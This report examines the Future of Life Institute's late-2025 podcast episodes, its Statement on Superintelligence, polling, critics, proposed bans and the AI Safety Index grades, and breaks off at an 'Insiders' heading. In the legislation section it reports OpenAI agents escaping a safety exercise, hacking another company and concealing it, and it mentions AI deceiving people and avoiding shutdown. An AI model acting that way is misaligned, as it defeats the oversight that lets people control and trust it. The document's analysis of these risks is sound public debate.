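# The Future of Life Institute Podcast, October to December 2025

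## What was the podcast, and what did it release in these three months?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of global catastrophe and human extinction, mainly from artificial intelligence, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. It makes grants, runs educational outreach, and promotes its views to the United Nations, the US government and European Union institutions. It is widely known for its open letters, especially one from March 2023 that asked AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2025 FLI released a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, and in December it published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on their safety practices.

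The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also publishes a podcast, which Gus Docker hosts and directs. Docker studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen and, according to FLI's *Gus Docker* page, is active in the Danish branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI risk as a priority. Episodes are usually one long conversation with one guest. FLI released 269 episodes between 2015 and June 2026, with a median length of 65 minutes.

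The guests share some terms. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI about as capable as people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. *Superintelligence* means AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A *frontier AI company* develops the most capable general-purpose models; OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were the usual examples in 2025.

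### The eight episodes

Between 3 October and 23 December 2025 the Future of Life Institute released eight episodes, a little over ten hours of audio in all.

| Date (2025) | Guest | Role | Length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October | Adam Gleave | Co-founder and CEO of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation | 1 h 19 min | Whether several imperfect safeguards together can contain AI risk |
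| 14 October | Parmy Olson | Technology columnist at Bloomberg | 47 min | The turn of AI labs from research to products |
| 24 October | Maya Ackerman | AI researcher; co-founder and CEO of WaveAI | 1 h 2 min | Creativity in people and machines |
| 7 November | Karl Koch | Founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative | 1 h 8 min | Protection for insiders who report safety risks |
| 14 November | Will MacAskill | Senior research fellow at Forethought | 2 h 3 min | How to make the future better, beyond avoiding catastrophe |
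| 27 November | Tyler Johnston | Executive director of the Midas Project, a watchdog group | 1 h 1 min | Transparency, and OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics |
| 12 December | Steven Adler | Former safety researcher at OpenAI | 1 h 29 min | Competition between AI companies and the limits of testing |
| 23 December | David Duvenaud | Associate professor at the University of Toronto | 1 h 19 min | How people could lose power without an AI takeover |

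Docker conducted seven of the eight interviews. The Gleave episode is a cross-post from *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast whose host is Nathan Labenz.

None of the eight guests appeared as a current employee of a frontier AI company, though Adler was a former one. Ackerman runs an AI business that makes tools for songwriters. The episodes discussed OpenAI a good deal, but no guest spoke for the company. None of the guests worked for FLI either, although FLI staff, including its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, appeared in 2026.

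The Future of Life Institute published short show notes and a time-stamped list of chapters with each episode, but little else in writing. Its *From Research Labs to Product Companies* (2025) page, for instance, has no transcript. The notes show what a conversation covered and roughly for how long, but they seldom give a guest's reasons. Ackerman's chapter "Alignment Damages Creativity" runs from 13:43 to 19:09, about five and a half minutes, and its heading doesn't indicate what evidence she offered. Readers who want the reasoning have to go to the guests' own books and papers, or to interviews they gave elsewhere.

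### Olson: what the money did to the mission

Olson's episode is the shortest of the eight and the most historical. According to the show notes, it covers how funding pressure changed the companies' missions, how much individual personalities mattered, what problems safety teams ran into, and how power in the industry consolidated. Olson had already made her case at length in *Supremacy* (2024), which won the Financial Times Business Book of the Year award. The book follows the founders Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who set out to build AGI to benefit humanity and each ended up dependent on a technology giant.

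More capable models need more computing power, which soon costs more than donors will pay. The investors who can cover the cost are mostly the large cloud companies, which own the data centres and want something to sell. Staff and computing time then move towards products. In Olson's telling, the founders' arrangements to protect the original purpose tend to fail under pressure from the investors, who pay for everything.

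The earlier case is DeepMind, the London laboratory Google bought in 2014. Google promised the founders an ethics board to oversee the technology, and they then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence. Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that Google had ended those talks without granting the founders that structure. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group and made the combined unit responsible for building its flagship models.

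OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founding announcement described research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns, at 100 times their stake for the first round, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Four years later the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. On 28 October 2025, two weeks after FLI released the Olson episode, OpenAI completed the conversion of its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

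OpenAI's "superalignment" team fits the same pattern. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and pledged it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote when he left that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

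The companies give a different account. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, it said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and talent, more than a nonprofit could raise. In this account, the money serves the mission, which is still to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI has also argued that gradual release is a safety measure because it gives society time to adapt and lets developers learn from real use. Google DeepMind also says its purpose is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity.

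Olson and the companies largely agree about the money, but they disagree about whether a mission can survive a change in who pays for it. The mission statements don't help much here, since almost any successful product could count as benefiting humanity. It seems more useful to look at times when financial interests and oversight conflicted. This happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and the investors' side prevailed. That supports Olson, though the board explained itself badly and may have lost for that reason as much as any other. In the companies' favor, OpenAI's nonprofit kept formal control of the company after the 2025 conversion, and a laboratory that had refused outside capital would probably have had no frontier models to make safe.

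The show notes also raise the role of personalities, which a book built around two founders may overstate. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose and a corporate form meant to protect that purpose. Within a few years it too was selling a chatbot and taking billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. Different people made different promises but arrived at much the same business model, which suggests that the cost of computing influences that model more than anyone's character does.

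### Ackerman: does alignment make machines less creative?

Ackerman's interview came ten days later. Its subject, machine creativity, seems at first out of place in a feed about catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Can Machines Be Truly Creative?* page, the interview starts from a definition of creativity as output that is both novel and valuable. Psychologists have long used a similar definition. It doesn't require consciousness or intention, so Ackerman can count evolution as creative. Natural selection has produced wings and eyes, which were new when they appeared and useful to the animals that had them. Since evolution has no mind, a computer's lack of one doesn't rule out creativity under this definition.

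The philosopher Berys Gaut, among others, disagrees with Ackerman's definition. He ties creativity to agency, so a new and valuable thing counts as creative only if someone made it with some purpose and understanding. On that view, evolution is creative only in a metaphorical sense, and whether machines can be creative remains an open question. Ackerman's definition is practical because people can test outputs against it, but someone still has to judge what is valuable. One chapter of the episode discusses how hard it is to measure something so subjective.

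Her second claim concerns hallucination, when a language model confidently produces falsehoods. In SuperDataScience's *Creative Machines*, an interview about the same book, she calls hallucination an inherent part of creativity for humans and machines alike. Inventing a melody and inventing a court case both mean producing something plausible that did not exist before, though the invented case causes harm if a lawyer relies on it. Ackerman complains that the industry designs with only the second case in mind. The notes to AI-Curious' *The Complicated Intersection of AI and Creativity* (2025) contrast today's "convergent" systems, which are safe and oracle-like, with "divergent" ones that would surprise their users, and connect the difference to incentives in large technology companies and venture capital. She would prefer what she calls humble creative machines, which help a person make something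 and claim no authority, and she has a commercial interest in them because she sells such tools.

The claim most relevant to AI safety is that alignment reduces creativity. Here "alignment" means training a model on human preferences after it has learned to predict text. Learning to predict text gives the model a probability *p*(*y*) for each possible answer *y* to a prompt. The developer then collects human judgments about which of two answers is better, fits a reward *r*(*y*) to those judgments, and trains the model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its starting point. In the ideal solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to *p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β), where β sets the penalty for drifting.

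*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can narrow a model's range. Suppose the human raters slightly prefer familiar wording, regardless of quality. The reward then contains an extra term, α log *p*(*y*), and the formula becomes *p*(*y*) raised to the power 1 + α/β, times the part that reflects real quality. When α is above zero, the exponent is above one, so the most likely of several equally good answers becomes even more likely. In an invented example, a model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally funny one 40% of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3, and after training the model tells the first joke 77% of the time. With hundreds of possible jokes, the effect is much stronger, and the model keeps repeating the same few.

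*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2023) tested for this narrowing by comparing how models summarised text and followed instructions before and after this stage of training. The researchers sampled many outputs for each input and measured how much they differed in wording and meaning. Training on human preferences substantially reduced the variety, but it also made the models better at handling inputs unlike those they had trained on.

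That second result complicates Ackerman's case. She defines creativity as requiring value as well as novelty, and a model that produces a wide range of poor answers offers only novelty. Preference training seems to make answers somewhat more valuable but somewhat less novel. Whether it reduces creativity overall depends on the task, since the loss of novelty matters more to a songwriter looking for an unexpected line than to someone who wants a summary.

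The loss also appears to be partly reversible. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with the probability of each. In creative writing, this raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Much of the range is therefore still in the model after alignment training, and a different prompt can bring it out. If variety can double while accuracy holds, the link Ackerman draws between invention and error is also weaker than "creativity is hallucination", another of the episode's chapter titles, suggests. She is right that current methods make models more uniform, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to raters' preference for the familiar, which the aim of alignment doesn't require developers to reward.

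### The podcast and the campaign

FLI released its Statement on 22 October, and the next podcast episode, Ackerman's on creativity, came out two days later. The show notes of the eight episodes name neither the Statement nor the Index, FLI's two main publications of the season, though Docker or a guest may have mentioned either one aloud. Judging by the notes, FLI did not use these episodes to promote either publication, and the Adler episode comes closest to the Statement's subject. It covers the rules and audits that might be needed before anyone trains a superintelligent model.

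Guests argued for a ban on the podcast both before and after these three months. On 18 September 2025, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international ban on research toward superintelligence. On 20 February 2026, the Future of Life Institute released "The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence", with Andrea Miotti, founder and chief executive of the nonprofit Control AI. Miotti wants a worldwide ban on AI systems that can outsmart and overpower humans, and the conversation compares the AI industry's lobbying with the history of tobacco regulation. It ends with things listeners can do, and the episode notes link to Control AI's tools for contacting lawmakers.

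The podcast's publisher thus campaigns on the questions its guests discuss. Olson and Ackerman had both made their arguments elsewhere first, so the campaigning is no reason to discount those arguments, but it matters more for who gets invited. An organisation that wants superintelligence prohibited chose these eight episodes, so they are a poor sample of expert opinion on AI, and how often a worry comes up in them is weak evidence of how widely experts share it.

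## What did the Statement on Superintelligence ask for, and how was it received?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus ..." and "strong public buy-in". In a preamble, FLI notes that many leading companies aim within the coming decade to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every cognitive task.

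The prohibition would cover development as well as release, so a company couldn't train a superintelligent system and keep it in the laboratory. Today's chatbots would stay legal, and so would specialised tools. FLI's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), asks for "controllable AI tools" in health, energy and education instead. (The page now shows a date of 27 March 2026, but the launch was in October 2025.)

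General-purpose models are the difficult case because companies improve them in steps, and nobody can tell in advance which step will produce superintelligence. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who signed the Statement, suggested a working rule of stopping any action with a substantial chance of being the immediate cause of superintelligence. This is a sensible reading, but it makes the Statement's scope depend on a forecast. A regulator who expected superintelligence in 2060 would stop nothing now, while one who expected it next year would stop most frontier research.

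FLI did not say who would decide whether either condition had been met. Governments set up a panel to assess the evidence on climate change, but no comparable body is responsible for determining whether scientists agree that an AI system is safe. "Public buy-in" could mean a referendum, a vote in parliament or favorable opinion polls, in one country or in all of them. The statement also sets no measurable capability threshold and includes no means of enforcement or way for states to check each other's compliance.

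Signatories described the demand differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, said it was an unequivocal call for a global ban. Which description fits depends on whether anyone could ever meet the conditions. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that nobody could meet them cleanly, which would make the prohibition permanent in practice. Drug makers and aircraft builders already have to show that their products are safe before selling them, but their regulators judge a particular product against written tests, and nobody has written such tests for superintelligence.

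FLI's pause letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It asked for no particular action, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed it. Like the pause letter, the 2025 Statement asks for an action, but it leaves the details open. Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter did harm because opponents have used it ever since to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI. He prefers the new text because it would not stop ordinary AI development today.

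### Who signed, and how many

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computer science's top prize. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan also signed, as did the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. O'Brien (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that the organisers hoped to appeal to Donald Trump's movement at a time when Trump's staff wanted fewer limits on AI. Evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope also signed.

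Max Tegmark, FLI's president, wrote to the chief executives of all the major US developers but didn't expect them to sign. He told O'Brien that they were stuck in a "race to the bottom", and that he wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in. Some of their employees did sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories.

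More than 700 people had signed the Statement at its launch, according to Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban*, and FLI reported over 15,000 signatures by that evening. Mowshowitz saw 32,214 when he wrote his post. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 in the last days of October, and FLI's newsletter reported almost 65,000 soon afterwards. FLI's page for the Statement later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

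The range of signatories is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines. It is weaker evidence that the danger is real, because Prince Harry and Bannon lack the relevant expertise that Hinton, Bengio and Russell have, and other prominent AI researchers did not sign.

### The poll

FLI released a poll with the Statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. It asked about "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts, and "superhuman" AI, which is close to what the Statement calls superintelligence.

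| View of development | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once confirmed safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| In favour of continuing under current conditions | 17% | 16% |

FLI's headline figure of 64% combines the first two answers for superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported them separately. The split matters because the 30% who said "never" want something stricter than the Statement, which allows for the prohibition to be lifted. Tegmark overstated the result when he said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Only 5% chose development "as quickly as possible", but the other 95% include people who were content with current conditions and people who had no clear view.

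The wording probably raised the numbers somewhat. Before the questions, respondents read that superhuman AI could outmaneuver human organisations in business or war, and that it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description did mention "enormous benefits" alongside "extreme risks", and respondents rated reasons on both sides. But the answer about waiting until the technology is safe didn't mention the downsides of waiting, which made it hard to object to.

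Respondents also tended to agree with whatever approach the pollsters offered. Overall, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, yet regulating AI like ordinary software was more popular than the pause. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

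Bryson Gillette found that 72% of people with high scores on its AI knowledge test wanted superhuman AI stopped or delayed, compared with 49% of those with low scores. However, the test gave points for answering that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured whether respondents had already heard worrying news about AI. When people rated their own knowledge, the pattern reversed, and those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge were among the most open to unrestricted development.

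Independent polls found similar attitudes but didn't test the same demand. In April 2025 Quinnipiac University found that 69% of US adults thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) notes. A later Quinnipiac University poll (2026) found low trust in AI and more concern than excitement. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* used a better method for contested policies. Its researchers gave 1,202 adults the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, which experts from both sides had checked. About three quarters of both Republicans and Democrats still wanted the US to work towards an international treaty on AI. Support for rules therefore seems to hold after people hear the opposing arguments,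 but a pollster would have to test the Statement's demand in the same way to know whether support for a prohibition would too.

### Objections and replies

The most prominent critic was Dean Ball, a former White House staffer now at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He called the Statement counterproductive and silly, and argued that people would be much less keen to sign it if it explained how a prohibition would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a vague statement of intent is useful because it shows people how many others share their concern, and the plans can come later. Tegmark gave the example of child labour, which campaigners wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to restrict.

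Ball is right about the difference. An inspector can see a ten-year-old in a factory, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. A law would have to limit something measurable in advance, such as computing power, or require developers to check for warning signs during training. This is an argument against enacting the Statement as written, but its supporters weren't proposing to do that. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed it, said that it was not a detailed policy and that much work remained.

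Ball's deeper objection, as the Marketing AI Institute explains it, is that the Statement could lead to one institution holding unchecked power. He asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. If nobody can, some authorised institution must build it while governments stop everyone else. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's argument and described the Statement as a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz replied that Ball and Krishnan had offered only two choices, a global authority or superintelligence as soon as it becomes possible, and that the second isn't attractive either. He agrees that nobody can strictly prove safety, but thinks developers could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with other technologies.

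Ball's argument depends on the prohibition ending. If nobody can show that superintelligence is safe, governments can leave the prohibition in place and no institution has to build it. Ball seems to accept this, since he said he would have kept quiet if the text had just been "we shouldn't do this ever". Even a permanent ban would need inspectors with access to large data centres around the world. That is considerable power, but much less than a monopoly on superintelligence, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites without weapons of its own.

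The critics also disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. Mowshowitz pointed out that if it is far away, as Krishnan believes, a prohibition would do little harm for years. This reply doesn't work against Ball, who told Wiblin that some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years. Ball nevertheless thinks that democratic governments should react to problems rather than try to anticipate them. That approach has worked for most technologies because societies survived their first serious accidents. Supporters of the Statement fear that societies might not survive a first accident with superintelligence.

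Rivals might also keep developing superintelligence. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that a Western ban would push research into less regulated countries and hand China a monopoly. President Trump has made a similar case for racing, most recently in September 2026, when he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the Statement, replied that neither country wins if it builds something it can't control. He noted that China's president, Xi Jinping, had asked for an agreement with President Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command.

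The two sides disagree mainly about whether the winner would stay in control. If so, coming second could be disastrous, and a country would be foolish to stop alone. If the winner would lose control, coming first is no better, and both countries have a reason to stop together. Harris's example shows that the two governments can agree on a limit, but a promise about nuclear command requires little sacrifice and is hard to check. Giving up superintelligence would require a much larger sacrifice, and each side would want proof that the other was complying.

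A ban would also delay benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that superintelligent tools could greatly speed up scientific discovery. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 58% of respondents thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, a signatory, answered that people can get AI's benefits more safely from controllable tools. That is plausible for many problems, but nobody knows how much specialised tools could achieve compared with a system that outperforms every scientist.

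A rough calculation shows how this dispute depends on how far ahead one looks and how much a delay would reduce the risk. Suppose superintelligence would bring steady benefits over *T* years, and a delay of *d* years would lower the chance of losing them all by *r*. The delay would lose about *d*/*T* of the benefits, so it is worthwhile if *r* is larger than *d*/*T*. For a ten-year delay to be worthwhile, the risk must fall by about 20 percentage points if one counts only the next 50 years, but by just one point if one counts the next thousand. This understates the case for waiting because it leaves out the value of what people already have, which extinction would also destroy.

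Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that other critics see talk of superintelligence as hype that helps the industry and distracts from the harm AI does now. Tegmark conceded in 2025 that companies overhyped a good deal, but said AI had still advanced faster than most people predicted. His answer has grown stronger since OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September 2026, which its president, Greg Brockman, said could qualify as AGI. The charge of distraction is also hard to reconcile with some signatories' concern about present harm. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about chatbots that "groom our kids", and FLI itself has since worked with the state of Florida on harm from AI companions.

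### Prohibition in law, December 2026

When the Statement appeared, the White House was hostile to its premise. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had recently dismissed "existential risk" from AI, and David Sacks, who led AI policy, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering the week before. No US or UK law prohibits developing superintelligence, but legislators in both countries have drafted bills that would.

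Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on the 23rd. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The US would also seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere.

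This goes well beyond FLI's demand, because the ban would be permanent, with no conditions for lifting it, and would cover less capable systems. The bill's definition includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems able to disempower humanity. If Brockman is right about Astra, the human performance criterion might already cover a product on sale. The bill would also ban systems with what Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans. Current models may well meet that test, since in July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents broke out of a safety exercise, hacked another company and tried to hide what they were doing. Ball's complaint about missing details thus had some merit, because legislators had to choose a threshold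 and chose one that could ban far more than superintelligence.

That incident seems to have done more for the bill than the Statement did. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the agents' messages at length and never mentioned the Statement. It also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their models outgrew their safeguards. Even some people who share Sanders's concern didn't back the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

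In September 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI, Andrea Miotti's organisation. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the bill defines such AI by its effects, covering systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace or get around human authorities. This definition avoids comparing machines with people across every task, but a regulator would still have to predict what a system could do before anyone built it. Bills from individual members rarely become law in the UK.

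The proposals with more momentum in the US Congress would regulate frontier AI without banning it outright. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. (The article appeared in Transformer, which has disclosed that FLI is a donor to its publisher.) Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.

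The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the Statement. Its sponsors include Representative Don Beyer, whom Mowshowitz lists among the Statement's signatories. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, a step towards the rules Steven Adler discussed on the podcast, which would apply before training. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Many people expect such research to lead to superintelligence, so the power could work as a conditional prohibition on superintelligence without having to define it. The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

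FLI widened its campaign in February 2026 by launching Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar effort to win AI safety rules at federal and state level. The companies also now talk more openly about limits. According to Common Dreams, Altman said in September that OpenAI had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", and by early December he and Brockman were calling for standards to keep people in control. They wanted rules that would let companies continue towards superintelligence, whereas FLI wants companies to stop until scientists and the public agree.

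## Who was checking the AI companies, and what did they find?

In late 2025, no US law required a company to show that a frontier model was safe before releasing it. Much of the checking fell to nonprofits and to current and former employees willing to speak up. FLI graded the companies in its AI Safety Index. The third edition, Winter 2025, came out on 3 December, and the best overall grade was a C+.

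### How the Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. It has 35 indicators, with four to ten in each of six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities), existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

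FLI collected public evidence until 8 November 2025. It also sent each company 34 questions on matters that companies seldom disclose, such as how they use new models internally before release. Five companies answered, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not. Eight outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. They used a written standard for each letter grade, but each decided how much weight to give each indicator. FLI turned the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

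The table also gives the grades from the next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which came out in July 2026 and added the French company Mistral.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Existential safety, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Existential safety, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | D | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | D | C (2.28) | D+ |
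| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | D | C (2.01) | D |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F | F (0.65) | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | F | D- (0.88) | F |
| Meta | D (1.10) | F | D+ (1.32) | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F | F (0.47) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | F | D- (0.87) | F |
| Mistral | – | – | F (0.33) | F |

Anthropic received a D for existential safety in Winter 2025, with reviewers' grades averaging 1.22. A D means a company's plans are vague or incomplete, while an A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards. FLI noted that Anthropic had published a research agenda and had promised to pause if its models reached certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. The company had also published 34 safety papers, more than any other, and had given an outside researcher the same access as an employee. But FLI found no explicit strategy for keeping AGI under control, no numerical limit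 on the risk of failure, and no public plan for monitoring models inside the company. Anthropic had promised a fuller account once its models could do the work of junior AI researchers, but reviewers thought that threshold was too high.

Anthropic's other five domain scores were 3.18, 2.43, 2.65, 2.82 and 3.74 (for information sharing), and its average across all six was 2.67, just short of a B-. Because every domain counts equally, a company can make up for a poor plan to control superintelligence by being open about other things. For a reader who worries mainly about extinction, the existential safety score is more relevant than the average, and no company got better than a D in it.

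That column reflects a very demanding standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) page, Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, asked for proof that companies could reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million. He took the figure from nuclear reactor requirements. Reactor engineers can estimate how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable failure data for superintelligence, so it is hard to see how any company could supply such proof today. Russell would say this is a reason not to build superintelligence.

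### Replies and objections

Companies said little about their grades. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the company takes a "rigorous, science-led approach to AI safety", and OpenAI said it shares its safety frameworks and evaluations to help raise industry standards. xAI replied to the Reuters reporter Zaheer Kachwala with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic response. None of these answers disputed a particular finding.

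FLI largely concedes the objection that the Index rewards disclosure rather than safety. It can't verify what companies report, and it admits that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. It chose indicators that have public evidence, so the Index leaves out important matters such as spending to protect models from theft.

The published scores allow a partial test of how much this matters. Without the information-sharing domain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep the top three places in the same order, but Meta rises from sixth to fourth. The gap between the leaders and the rest therefore doesn't depend on that domain, though the order of the lower-ranked companies does. The test is partial because openness also helps in the other domains, where a reviewer can't give credit for a safeguard nobody outside the company knows about.

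The reviewers' judgment is also subjective. FLI required at least three grades per domain, so one reviewer who marked a company a full letter lower in one domain could lower its overall score by almost 0.06. Meta trailed Z.ai by 0.02. FLI argues that experts need discretion to stress what matters most, but acknowledges that this can conflict with consistency. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. Publishing the spread of grades without reviewers' names would show this.

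FLI also campaigns against what most of these companies are trying to build. It says that independent experts, chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, assign the grades, but FLI picked the experts, wrote the indicators and assembled the evidence. One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether a company has endorsed FLI's Statement on Superintelligence. Z.ai's chief executive had signed it, and reviewers credited the company for it. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, this one would make up a sixtieth of the overall score, too little to affect the main results but enough to decide which of Z.ai and Meta ranked higher. The indicator measures agreement with FLI's policy, and FLI would have a stronger claim to impartiality without it.

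Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators and is meant to measure only transparency. FLI tries to judge whether the companies' practices are any good, which is harder and more important but requires relying more on opinion.

Tegmark said in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) that companies had begun to take the Index more seriously. Four of the five American companies now answered the survey, and Google had become more open about its whistleblowing policy. These changes are some evidence that the grades put pressure on companies. However, answering a survey is easier than delaying a product, and Tegmark wants a regulator that would approve models before sale, as is done with drugs.

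### Summer 2026

Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta scored higher in July 2026. OpenAI lost only 0.03 points but fell from a C+ to a C, and Anthropic's 2.66 is close to its 2.64 in the Summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The panel also changed slightly between editions, so small differences in score mean very little.

xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh is too large to explain that way. Reviewers saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. xAI had therefore stopped answering since the previous edition, while Meta had started. The company that opened up rose and the one that closed down fell, which is what one would expect if the Index rewards disclosure, but also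 if companies that take safety seriously are more willing to discuss it.

The most important finding in the July edition was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all, according to the Future of Life Institute, weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger points. Some made a pause conditional on what competitors did. Several of the safety frameworks that earned credit in 2025 had rested partly on those pledges. Existential safety was again the weakest domain. Its best grade on the scorecard was a D+, though the institute's summary says only that no company exceeded a C-. Reviewers also criticised the companies' growing military work.

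### Insiders

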